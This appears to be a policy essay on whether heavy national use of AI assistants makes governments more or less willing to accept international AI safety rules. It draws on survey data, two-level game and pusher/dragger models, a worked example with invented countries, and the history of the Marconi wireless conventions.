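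Light users could be either more or less willing to accept AI risk. Arland has few gains to protect, so it would lose little by being cautious, but it may also accept extra risk to catch up. In Ipsos' AI Monitor survey of 30 countries, reported in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52 per cent of people were excited about products that use AI and 53 per cent were nervous. Excitement tended to be highest in countries where people most expected AI to help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Thailand is still a light user by Microsoft's estimate, so hope of future gains can make a country enthusiastic before it depends on AI.

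### What a government can get ratified

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes international negotiation as a "two-level game" in which negotiators bargain both with foreign governments and with groups at home whose approval they need. That approval might be a vote in parliament or the cooperation of the industries that would have to carry out the deal. Putnam called all the deals that would win approval a country's win-set. Governments can reach a deal that both will ratify only if their win-sets overlap.

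Suppose that negotiators are discussing how long testing should delay each new model. The other countries would ratify any delay of at least six months. Belmark would ratify delays only up to some maximum, which falls as its firms come to rely on assistants. If the negotiators settle in the middle of any overlap, the results might be:

| Use in Belmark | Longest delay Belmark would ratify | Delays all sides would ratify | Result |
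|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 months | 6 to 10 months | 8 months |
| Heavy | 7 months | 6 to 7 months | 6.5 months |
| Very heavy | 4 months | None | No deal |

Moving from light to heavy use strengthens Belmark's negotiator, who can truthfully say that parliament would reject eight months, but if use becomes very heavy, a deal is impossible.

Other governments have reason to doubt a negotiator who blames parliament, because any negotiator would benefit from doing so. Peter Evans, in the conclusion to *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a book of case studies on Putnam's theory, found that leaders rarely limited their own options on purpose and that the tactic seldom worked. Belmark's negotiator would be more convincing if foreign officials could see for themselves how many hospitals used assistants.

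A win-set can also shift without shrinking. If a faulty model sent dozens of Belmark's patients home too early, parliament might insist on at least five months of testing and accept up to nine. The other countries could then get Belmark to accept a longer delay than it would have before the accident.

Putnam argued that domestic groups compare a deal with what would happen without one. If Belmark's assistants will keep running whether or not it signs, its hospitals can safely oppose the agreement. If a supplier state makes access conditional on signing, the same hospitals could lose their assistants if Belmark refuses, and they may become the agreement's strongest supporters. The more they rely on assistants, the harder they would push against signing in the first case and for it in the second.

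Finally, a government may sign an agreement in good faith and then be unable to keep it, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Workplace bans on AI suggest this could be a problem. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked employees who use AI whether they had broken their employer's rules, for example by uploading sensitive information to a public tool. Among those whose employer had banned generative AI, 67 per cent said they had, compared with 33 per cent of those whose employer had no policy. A ban gives people more rules to break, and some employers may have imposed one because of earlier breaches. Even so, the bans clearly didn't stop people from using AI.

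### Comparing countries

The study by Gillespie and colleagues, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents in emerging economies used AI more and were more positive about it:

| Share of respondents (%) | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least every few months | 58 | 80 |
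| Are willing to trust AI | 39 | 57 |
| Feel worried about AI | 64 | 56 |
| Are concerned about harmful outcomes | 79 | 78 |
| Think benefits outweigh risks | 38 | 50 |
| Think current safeguards are adequate | 37 | 55 |

The contrast is sharper between individual countries. In India, 92 per cent of respondents used AI at least every few months, and 48 per cent thought it needed regulation. In Finland, 55 per cent used it that often, and 86 per cent thought it needed regulation.

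The survey behind these figures, which seem to link heavy use with tolerance, reached people through online panels, and half of the whole sample had a university education. When Pew Research Center interviewed Indians face to face in early 2025, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*), so 92 per cent of the population can't have been using it regularly. India's low score on Anthropic's index also suggests that use is less common than the online figure implies. The online respondents may represent India's AI users fairly well, but not the voters its government must answer to.

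Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in the United States and Italy.

Across the 23 countries in both studies, the correlation between regular use in the Melbourne data and concern in Pew's is about −0.3. (A correlation of −1 would mean that concern fell in perfect step with use, and 0 would mean no such relationship.) Without India and Nigeria, the two countries with the highest reported use, the correlation weakens to −0.1. The pattern is no clearer with Microsoft's estimates of use. France and South Korea have proportionally more users than the United States and are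 less concerned, but Japan has proportionally fewer and is also less concerned.

Changes over time are more informative, because a country's income, age structure and political culture don't change much in two years. Gillespie and colleagues asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024, using a new sample each time. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, and the share of people who felt worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50 to 41 per cent, while support for regulation stayed at 71 per cent.

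The rise in use may not have caused the rise in worry. In the United States, use at work rose from 37 to 66 per cent, and average worry rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In Finland, use rose only from 56 to 57 per cent, but worry rose by 0.5 points. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the two changes is close to zero. Something that reached every country, such as news coverage or more capable models, seems a more likely explanation.

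Public support for international rules is high but may not be firm. In each of the 47 countries, at least 60 per cent of respondents agreed that international law should regulate AI. This was true even in India, where only 48 per cent agreed that AI needed regulation at all, so some people probably agreed with whatever statement they saw. The question also included no trade-offs. A voter in Belmark could support international AI law in general but oppose a rule that delayed a better assistant for the local hospital.

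### Other differences between countries

Age alone could produce a misleading link between AI use and attitudes. In the Melbourne data, over 80 per cent of people under 35 used AI regularly, compared with under half of those aged 55 and over. Support for regulation was 61 per cent in the youngest group and 79 per cent in the oldest. If two countries contained only these two age groups, with the young making up three-quarters of adults in one and a quarter in the other, support for regulation would be 65.5 per cent in the younger country and 74.5 per cent in the older one. The younger country would use AI more and support regulation less, even if using AI had no effect on anyone's views.

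Age can't be the whole explanation, since Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remained after they adjusted for age and education. Trust in government also varies widely. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 per cent of Greeks. Greeks were also more likely to be concerned about AI, at 47 per cent compared with 19 per cent of Indians. People who trust their government may feel safer with AI however much they use it.

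The effect could also run the other way, if people who fear AI avoid using it.

### What studies of individuals show

Within countries, the groups that use AI most are generally less supportive of regulation. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54 per cent of people with high incomes thought regulation was necessary, compared with 72 to 75 per cent of everyone else, although both groups were about equally concerned about harmful outcomes. One possible reason for the difference is that expected benefits were almost three times as strong a predictor of trust in AI as perceived risks in the study's statistical model. Users may therefore accept AI because they expect larger gains, even though they see much the same dangers.

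*Adopting AI*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), used American surveys from 2018 and 2020 to compare attitudes to self-driving vehicles and automated surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. But respondents in general were less supportive when the technology would directly affect their own lives, especially if it took over a task they already knew how to do. If that also holds for assistants, Belmark's doctors might welcome AI in the tax office but resist it on their own wards.

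Beliefs about AI's usefulness and danger are closely linked. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that 23.3 per cent of people who strongly agree that AI makes life easier are highly concerned about it becoming uncontrollable, compared with 63.9 per cent of those who reject its usefulness. These figures relate concern to opinions about AI rather than to use of it, and people who dislike AI may answer every question about it negatively. Even among people who thought current regulation too strict, 72.9 per cent supported specific legal rules for AI.

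Use seems to matter less among experts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers about future systems that could have experiences of their own. Researchers who used generative AI more were more supportive of developers trying to build such systems, but their views on how governments should respond did not differ significantly.

People are often both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 per cent of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent felt worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent felt both. A politician could truthfully cite this survey to argue for or against a limit on AI.

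Young Americans show that a group can use AI heavily and still become more worried about it. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among people over 30, most of the rise came in the first two years, but among younger adults it has continued. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of under-30s are mainly concerned, up 24 points since 2021. Many of them fear for their jobs, and using a capable assistant more could easily increase that fear.

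None of these studies can show that using an assistant changes a person's attitude to risk. A better test would be to give free subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves' views on regulation a year later. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and it would still miss much of Belmark's dependence on assistants, since a patient may rely on the hospital's assistant without ever having used one.

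### Dependence and caution in cyber conflict

The best-known argument that dependence should make a country cautious comes from Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. In *Cyber War* (2010), they argued that a country's reliance on computer networks is a military weakness, because it gives an enemy more to attack. They scored five countries on their ability to attack, their ability to defend and their lack of dependence, with higher scores being better:

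| Country | Attack | Defence | Lack of dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Russia | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The United States comes last despite having the best attackers. The scores are rough judgements, and giving each column equal weight is arbitrary. If we leave out dependence, the United States and North Korea tie on 9. Clarke and Knake concluded that the United States should seek a treaty banning cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, which would protect the countries that relied most on that infrastructure.

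Some evidence suggests that dependence restrains states. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American planners had prepared a cyberattack to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials feared that the damage could spread to banks in other countries, perhaps including the United States, and the plan never won approval. Joseph Nye later used the term "entanglement" for this kind of restraint, in which a state holds back because an attack would also hurt itself.

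Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found wider signs of restraint in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists* (2014). Only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and most incidents were minor. But their count can't show that dependence caused this restraint. States may have held back because cyberattacks achieved little, or some attacks may have gone undiscovered.

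Other evidence points against the theory. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. If so, the United States, which Clarke and Knake considered the most dependent country, helped carry out one of the most destructive cyberattacks then known. It had also resisted a treaty on cyber weapons since Russia first proposed one in 1998. American officials doubted that anyone could verify such a treaty, and the United States would have had to give up some of its advantage in attack.

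Belmark is a simpler case because it has a lot to protect and few means of attack to give up. We expect it to support promises not to attack hospitals or tax systems, and rules requiring developers to report security flaws. It might not support limits on AI itself, since a country can fear attacks on its networks and still connect more services to them.

In 2007, cyberattacks disrupted Estonia's banks, newspapers and government websites during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Estonia was already unusually reliant on online services, and it kept adding more after the attacks. It later stored backup copies of important government data in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working if an attack disabled its own data centres. In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of Estonia's voters cast their ballots online.

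## Which countries gain most from a strict safety agreement?

For countries that rely on AI assistants, a strict safety agreement might lower the chance of a disaster but also take away something they use. Whether they gain depends on which effect is larger. Estonia faced a similar choice with cyberattacks. It had good reason to want protection, but it did not want to give up the online services that attackers could disrupt.

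In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta used this kind of comparison to explain why some countries demand strict pollution rules and others resist them. They considered how badly the pollution harms a country and how much it would cost the country to cut it, as a share of national income. Rating each as high or low gives four roles:

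| | Low exposure to harm | High exposure to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of compliance | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of compliance | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with bystanders and intermediates in between. On climate change, for example, small island states have wanted action even when most other developing countries were sceptical, because they are more exposed to rising seas and tropical storms. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta call such exposure "ecological vulnerability", which is unrelated to a country's vulnerability to a cut-off.

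A country's role can change when cheaper technology lowers the cost of compliance or new information alters how exposed the country thinks it is. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, after Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered.

### How well the model predicts

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, found that the model's predictions were largely right for the ozone layer negotiations. For acid rain in Europe, the predictions were right only about the pushers, because most countries in the other three groups did little.

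The model did worse on climate change. Rowlands (1995), in *Explaining national climate change policies*, used it to predict the positions of 24 OECD countries and got 11 right. With three possible responses, random guessing would get about 8 right on average, and would do at least as well as the model about one time in seven.

Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), tested a larger group by comparing the model's predictions for 116 countries with their pledges to cut emissions. The model gave 32 per cent of them the right role, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Including near misses raises the figure to 68 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent by chance. The test was also rough, because Schuster classed the countries with the top quarter of pledges as pushers, so there had to be 29 pushers however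 weak the pledges were.

Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, studied the opening positions of more than 100 governments at the 2009 Copenhagen summit. Countries more exposed to climate change took positions closer to the middle on funding for emission cuts, but exposure had no clear effect on their positions on the cuts themselves. The size of a country's fossil-fuel industry had no clear effect on its position on either issue. This is only an indirect test of the model, because Bailer and Weiler measured how far a position was from the middle, not how strict it was. By their measure, a country demanding very deep cuts could look as uncooperative as one that wanted hardly any.

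Critics also object that the model leaves out leaders and domestic politics. Kawashima (1997) interviewed experts about how five industrialised countries set their carbon dioxide policies. The experts thought political leaders were among the most decisive influences in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, where leaders pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the evidence of harm. Leaders can also block agreements. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the 1985 protocol on acid rain, but Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Genovese (2019) adds in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade* that the cost of cutting pollution rarely has the same effect everywhere, because particular industries' interests matter.

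Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that leaders and domestic politics can shape a country's position, but say their model is meant to give a first estimate for many countries from only two facts about each. They argue that anyone who adds factors should show that the additions explain substantially more. That is a fair defence of a simple model, but a first estimate that was wrong for 13 of 24 countries is a poor guide to what a government will say at a conference. The model is more useful for working out what a country stands to gain.

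### A worked example for AI

Nobody appears to have published a version of this model for countries that use AI assistants. The closest work, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), considers when two superpowers would each benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Its model does not include customers. The following example therefore applies Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's idea to AI assistants, using invented numbers.

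A country's benefit and cost from a safety rule can be written as:

benefit = fall in the chance of a disaster × what the disaster would cost the country

cost = output that relies on assistants × share of it the rule removes × share of that loss that substitutes cannot replace

Suppose that Belmark and Arland each have a national output of 100 a year, of which assistants support 10 in Belmark and 2 in Arland. A proposed rule would make developers withdraw some models already in use, which would cut the chance of a disaster that year by half a percentage point. If the disaster would cost each country a full year's output, the expected benefit to each is 0.005 × 100, or 0.5.

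Withdrawing the models removes 20 per cent of the output that relies on assistants, and substitutes can replace half of that. Belmark's output therefore falls by 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.0, and Arland's by 2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2. Before these losses, the agreement is worth 0.5 to each country, so Arland gains 0.3 overall and Belmark loses 0.5.

Belmark changes sides if the disaster would cost it 250. This could happen if the disaster disabled the assistants too, and Belmark took years to rebuild services that its staff no longer knew how to run by hand. The benefit would then be 0.005 × 250, or 1.25, and Belmark would gain 0.25. The results for both countries match the four roles:

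| | Disaster would cost 100 | Disaster would cost 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Arland (rule costs 0.2) | Bystander, gains 0.3 | Pusher, gains 1.05 |
| Belmark (rule costs 1.0) | Dragger, loses 0.5 | Intermediate, gains 0.25 |

Arland benefits from the rule if the disaster would cost it more than 40. For Belmark, the figure is 200.

When the danger was a faulty model in Belmark's own hospitals, heavier use multiplied the gains and losses from testing by the same factor. But a disaster such as an engineered pandemic could harm Arland as much as Belmark, so heavier use increases Belmark's losses from a strict rule without increasing its gains. Heavy users therefore have more reason to accept strict rules against dangers that spread through the assistants than against dangers that every country shares.

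Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their classification becomes less reliable when countries differ little. This is a problem for the most extreme risks. If AI caused human extinction, every country would lose everything, so countries would differ only in how much the rules cost them.

Better substitutes could also change Belmark's position. If they replaced 80 per cent of the lost output, the rule would cost Belmark only 0.4, and Belmark would gain from it even if the disaster would cost the country 100. Falling costs similarly made countries more willing to accept strict rules on ozone. But if the rule also covered the open-weight models that Belmark planned to fall back on, and nothing else could replace them, the rule's cost to Belmark would rise to 2.0.

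The least certain number is the half-percentage-point reduction in the chance of disaster, because nobody can measure how much a rule lowers the risk of something that has never happened. If the reduction were only a tenth of a point, the expected benefit to each country of avoiding a loss of 100 would be 0.1, and even Arland would lose from the rule.

Voters may also care more about costs than this arithmetic assumes. In *Benchmarking climate support*, an experiment on attitudes to the European Union's Green Deal, people became less supportive when they learned how much their country was contributing. Information about their country's exposure to climate change had a weaker and less consistent effect. A gain of 0.25 might therefore not persuade Belmark's parliament.

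### What each type of rule would cost users

Under a pause on training, Belmark would lose only future improvements to its assistants. If new models would have added 5 per cent a year to the value of the output that relies on assistants, Belmark would lose about 0.5 in the first year and 1.0 in the second, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for Arland. A short pause might therefore suit Belmark even if a long one wouldn't, unless the danger from new models was also growing.

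Heavy users should therefore care a lot about how a pause ends. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would set the conditions for safe development. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow a halt lasting decades.

That draft is meant to preserve access to current, safe uses of AI, but its rules on chips could affect Belmark's backup plans. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 35 of them just to hold Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter. Belmark could still run the model on its own servers, but only with international inspectors monitoring how it used them.

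A recall, which withdraws models already in use, would harm users immediately. In the example, it costs Belmark 1.0 in the first year, twice as much as a pause. A recall also becomes more likely if governments wait too long to pause. According to the draft, once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as further training. By then, assistants might support 20 of Belmark's output, and the same recall would cost it 2.0. Heavy users therefore have a reason to support an early pause, even if they would prefer no pause.

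Outside testing and limits on deployment would usually cost less than a pause. If every new model arrived six months late, Belmark would lose about 0.25 a year on the same assumptions. But the cost would be closer to that of a recall if the rules also covered models already on sale and some of them failed.

Incident reporting would cost users very little. Suppose it took staff time worth 0.1 per cent of the output that relies on assistants. Belmark's cost would be 0.01, so reporting would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a loss of 100 by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Belmark would also benefit more than Arland from other countries' reports, because the reports could warn Belmark's hospitals about faults in models they use every day.

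Access controls would hurt foreign users most. Suppose the American government allowed only Americans to use a powerful model. An American hospital could keep using it, but a hospital in Belmark would have to find a substitute. The restriction might stop some criminals from getting the model, which would help both countries, but Belmark would still be exposed to accidents and misuse in the United States. If the model were withdrawn worldwide, Belmark would lose no more than it already had, and more of the danger would be removed. A foreign country that uses the model heavily might therefore prefer a worldwide withdrawal.

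### Developers, chip suppliers and data-centre hosts

A country can have a large stake in an agreement even if its people hardly use AI assistants. The United States and China would bear most of the direct costs to developers, including lost sales and wasted investment. According to the draft treaty, the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

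Chip suppliers would lose export sales in a pause. Leicht's examples in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* are chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, memory from South Korea and chips from Taiwan. Suppose AI chips account for 8 of a country's output of 100, and a pause on training cuts those sales by a quarter. The country would lose 2.0 a year, four times what Belmark would lose in the pause's first year, even if none of its citizens had ever used an assistant. Incident reporting, by contrast, would hardly affect its exports.

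Countries that host data centres would be less affected by a pause if their computers mainly ran finished models for customers. A recall would hurt them more, because it would leave some of those computers idle. They would also have to let inspectors in.

Some suppliers might gain from strict rules. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries hoping to sell pollution-control technology favoured stricter limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and acid rain. The draft AI treaty calls for tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would show whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. A country that made chips with these mechanisms could lose some ordinary sales but gain customers who needed the new chips to comply.

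These interests can conflict within one country. Microsoft estimates that about 40 per cent of working-age South Koreans use AI, and South Korean companies supply memory for the chips used to train it. The country's hospitals might accept a pause that its memory makers would oppose, so its use of assistants is not enough to predict its government's position.

### Do countries without frontier AI bear the risk without the benefit?

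Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI "may capture the risks while failing to reap the benefits". Criminals can use a model against people anywhere, and a factory in Belmark could lose customers to foreign rivals that use AI to cut prices. Meanwhile, the supplier state may reserve the best models for domestic buyers.

If Leicht is right, countries outside the race for superintelligence have more reason to want it stopped. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. Their full model includes uncertainty about who would win, but a simpler version supposes that a superpower is certain to win if it races and avoids disaster, and gets nothing if it pauses. Racing is then worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe, so the superpower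 should race unless that harm exceeds about 5.7. If only a tenth of the benefits reached Arland, it would want the race stopped once the harm it would suffer exceeded about 0.6.

Belmark would get more of the benefits because it uses assistants more. If it received 0.4, its threshold would be about 2.3, four times Arland's. So the claim that countries without frontier AI get little in return is more convincing for light users than for heavy ones. However, Leicht is mainly concerned with middle powers, many of which use AI heavily.

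A safety agreement also wouldn't prevent all the harms Leicht describes. Outside testing wouldn't help Belmark's factory, because a thoroughly tested model could help the factory's rivals cut their prices just as well as an untested one. A training pause might give the factory more time to adapt. But Leicht advises middle powers to secure access to American frontier AI and use it well. If Belmark followed that advice, more of its output would depend on assistants, and strict limits on them would hurt its economy more.

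Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer countries are especially exposed to AI's risks. They expect companies in rich countries to automate work they now send abroad, such as telemarketing and IT services. They also warn that AI could make armed conflicts more destructive and help repressive governments stay in power. These harms are forecasts and depend on systems far more capable than those of 2024. Some, such as the loss of outsourced jobs, would need economic policies rather than safety rules.

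A common reply is that poor countries have more urgent problems. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of these countries' attention and resources. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that existing AI governance sidelines many developing countries' priorities, and Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) similarly criticises rules shaped by Western governments and companies. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* warns that licensing and heavy reporting requirements could slow AI adoption in developing countries.

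That warning applies to the worked example, which counts only Arland's current use. If Arland expects assistants to support 6 of its output within a few years, it would then lose 0.6 from the same withdrawal. If its benefit was still 0.5, the rule would leave it worse off. A light user that hopes to catch up may therefore have good reason to oppose a strict agreement, even if it would lose little today.

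The argument about urgent problems better explains why Arland's government might not join the talks. It may have only a few officials who can follow technical negotiations, and they might achieve more in talks on debt or vaccines. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* describes the view that only the few countries producing the most advanced AI need to coordinate to reduce most of the global risk. If that view is right, Arland could skip the talks and still be safer, though it would have no say over which dangers the agreement covered. GovAI favours including countries like Arland anyway, partly because advanced AI capabilities are spreading beyond the countries that first develop them.

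## How did reliance on wireless and nuclear power shape earlier safety treaties?

Belmark and Arland are invented, but real governments have had to decide whether to accept safety rules for a technology they relied on. They negotiated rules for wireless at sea before the First World War, and for nuclear power stations in 1994 and 2015. In both cases, a country's position depended less on how much it used the technology than on what the proposed rule would have made it give up, such as a favourable contract or an old reactor.

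### A network closed to rivals

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, set up a company in London in 1897 to sell wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio. The Marconi Company soon had by far the largest network of ship and coastal stations. Except in emergencies, its stations refused messages from ships that used a rival's equipment. In *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy*, Balbi describes how the German emperor's brother sailed home from the United States on a ship with German equipment and couldn't reach either side of the Atlantic because the Marconi stations wouldn't answer.

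The policy helped Marconi sell equipment because shipowners who bought its apparatus could reach the whole network, while those with German sets could reach only the few stations that would accept their messages.

Italy had accepted this policy in agreements made in 1903 and 1904. Marconi let the Italian government use his patents free of charge and copy his instruments. In return, Italy's commercial stations could exchange messages only with other Marconi stations for 14 years, except in emergencies.

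In 1905, Marconi offered to cancel the contract. The Italian postal ministry declined, mainly because the government would have lost its free use of the patents. The company's managing director admitted in a letter the next year that acceptance would have been very awkward, but said there had been little chance of it. Balbi calls the arrangement a kind of blackmail. That seems too strong, since Italy could have left but valued the patents more. But the company could make the offer safely because Italy had no equally good alternative.

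### The Berlin conferences

Germany invited eight other countries to Berlin in August 1903 to discuss rules for wireless. Its delegation wanted to stop anyone from imposing a single system on the rest, according to the United Nations communications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in its summary of *Documents of the Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1904). All nine countries except Britain and Italy backed a draft that would make coastal stations accept messages from any ship, whatever system it used.

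Britain entered a general reservation, while Italy gave specific reasons. For example, the draft asked countries to publish technical details that would help ships and coastal stations communicate, but Italy said its agreements with Marconi required it to keep such details secret. The texts appear in Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963).

The company also had an ally in the Italian delegation, the naval officer Luigi Solari. He argued that the world should, for the time being, adopt the best available system as its only one, which would then have been Marconi's. Balbi reports evidence that the company was already paying Solari in 1903, two years before it formally hired him.

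A larger conference in Berlin produced the first radiotelegraph convention in November 1906. The United States pushed hardest for open exchange. In *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (1906), the American ambassador reported that the US Navy was using eight different systems and had found that they worked well together. The American delegates therefore represented a heavy user that stood to gain a good deal from an open network at little risk.

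The conference adopted the rule for coastal stations. Britain was able to sign because a government could exempt some of its stations if it opened others in the same area to every ship.

The Americans then demanded that ships also exchange messages with each other, whatever their equipment. A British delegate told them that Britain would fight this "tooth and nail". Britain later offered to accept the rule for messages about saving life and property. The Americans wanted it to cover all messages, and almost every delegation eventually agreed with them. To keep Britain from walking out, the conference put the rule in a supplementary agreement that countries could sign separately.

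Of the 27 delegations that signed the main convention, 21 also signed the supplementary agreement. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not. Italy declared that it couldn't ratify even the main convention until its Marconi contracts expired or the company agreed to change them.

The dispute was about ordinary paid messages, on which the company's business depended. The main convention already required every station to give distress calls absolute priority, and none of the six was defending a right to ignore them.

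Reliance on Marconi explains the British and Italian refusals, but Tower doesn't connect the other four to the company. Mexico refused the rule for ships but promised not to exempt any of its coastal stations. A British member of parliament quoted in Hansard (1907), the record of parliamentary debates, said that Persia and Uruguay had nothing to do with wireless. If so, neither country had any wireless to protect, yet Persia refused and Uruguay signed.

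### Britain's escape clause

Britain also relied on the Marconi Company but had kept more freedom than Italy. A 1904 law required anyone operating wireless to have a government licence. While negotiating Marconi's licence that August, the Post Office made the company promise to accept messages from other systems if Britain joined an international convention requiring it.

Richard Haldane, the war secretary, described this clause to the House of Commons in July 1907, when opponents tried to stop the government from ratifying the Berlin convention. He said it disposed of any claim that the company was losing a right. The clause also casts some doubt on Tower's report that Britain couldn't fully accept the rule for coastal stations without breaking its contracts. The postmaster general told parliament that British delegates had orders not to accept open exchange without safeguards for naval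 and commercial interests (Hansard, 1906). The delegates may have blamed the contracts partly to get those safeguards, much as a negotiator might blame parliament. The contracts may have been a real obstacle to exchange between ships, which the 1904 clause may not have covered.

Italy's contract resembles some that governments might sign for AI assistants. Suppose an American developer gives Belmark a large discount for promising to keep details of the system confidential for ten years. Other countries then propose a treaty on incident reporting or outside testing. Belmark might have to break its contract or stay out of the treaty, even if its hospitals would benefit from joining. It could avoid this choice by copying the British clause and requiring the developer to comply with any safety agreement Belmark later joins. Belmark should ask for this clause before it signs, while the developer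 still wants the sale.

The comparison with AI is weaker when we consider whom the rules hurt. Open exchange made wireless more useful to customers because each set could reach more ships, and it mostly hurt the Marconi Company. A limit on AI could take something away from users. Wireless also wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1906. It mainly served ships and navies, so a country could have lost it without much effect on its hospitals or tax offices.

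### What the Titanic changed

The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, and about 1,500 people died. Seven weeks later, another radiotelegraph conference opened in London. By 12 June, Britain, Italy and Japan had accepted the rule on exchange between ships that they had refused in 1906, according to an official announcement in The Marconigraph (1912), the Marconi company's magazine. Much of the movement towards open exchange had come before the sinking, although the timing makes it look as if the disaster changed the three countries' positions.

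| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1907 | The House of Commons defeats a motion protesting against ratification of the Berlin convention |
| June 1910 | The United States requires wireless on large ocean-going passenger ships |
| February 1911 | The Marconi Company relaxes its contract with Italy |
| February 1912 | The US Senate begins to reconsider the Berlin convention, which it had failed to approve in 1908 |
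| April 1912 | The Titanic sinks |
| June 1912 | Britain, Italy and Japan accept exchange between ships |
| July 1912 | The London convention adds rules on operators' hours and emergency power |
| January 1914 | Governments sign the first convention on safety of life at sea |

In the 1907 debate, Sir Edward Sassoon, who led the opponents, warned that the Berlin convention would either ruin the company or cost it its foreign business. The motion failed, and the convention took effect in 1908. Four years later, the company advertised in The Marconigraph that more than 1,300 merchant ships carried its equipment. Sassoon's forecast was badly wrong, though the exemptions may have limited the harm to the company.

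In Italy, the Marconi company changed the contract after France and Germany pressed the Italian government to let Italian stations communicate with French and German ships. The change allowed Italy to ratify the Berlin convention and attend the London conference. Balbi writes that Marconi had by then essentially abandoned its old policy of ignoring ships with rival equipment. The growth of wireless probably contributed to this shift. A German report to the London conference found that the number of non-military ships with wireless had risen from 52 to 926 in four years. As more ships carried rival equipment, ignoring them would have become more of a nuisance to Marconi's own customers.

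The United States had argued for open exchange in Berlin, but it took more than five years to approve the treaty. Wireless companies and amateur operators opposed regulation, and the Senate was sympathetic to business. The countries that had joined the Berlin convention then withdrew the American invitation to the London conference. Howeth reports that the Senate's foreign relations committee hastily took up the treaty again, and the Senate approved it before the conference opened. The prospect of having no say in the next set of rules seems to have persuaded the Senate to act.

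The sinking of the Titanic can't explain most of the shift to open exchange of messages between different wireless systems. Britain, Italy and Japan already accepted exchange in cases of distress, and the Marconi company's resistance had weakened before the ship sailed. The sinking might have hastened the last step in June 1912. The Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy*, a report from the time, presented the new agreement alongside evidence from the Titanic inquiries that ships with Marconi equipment communicated only with one another.

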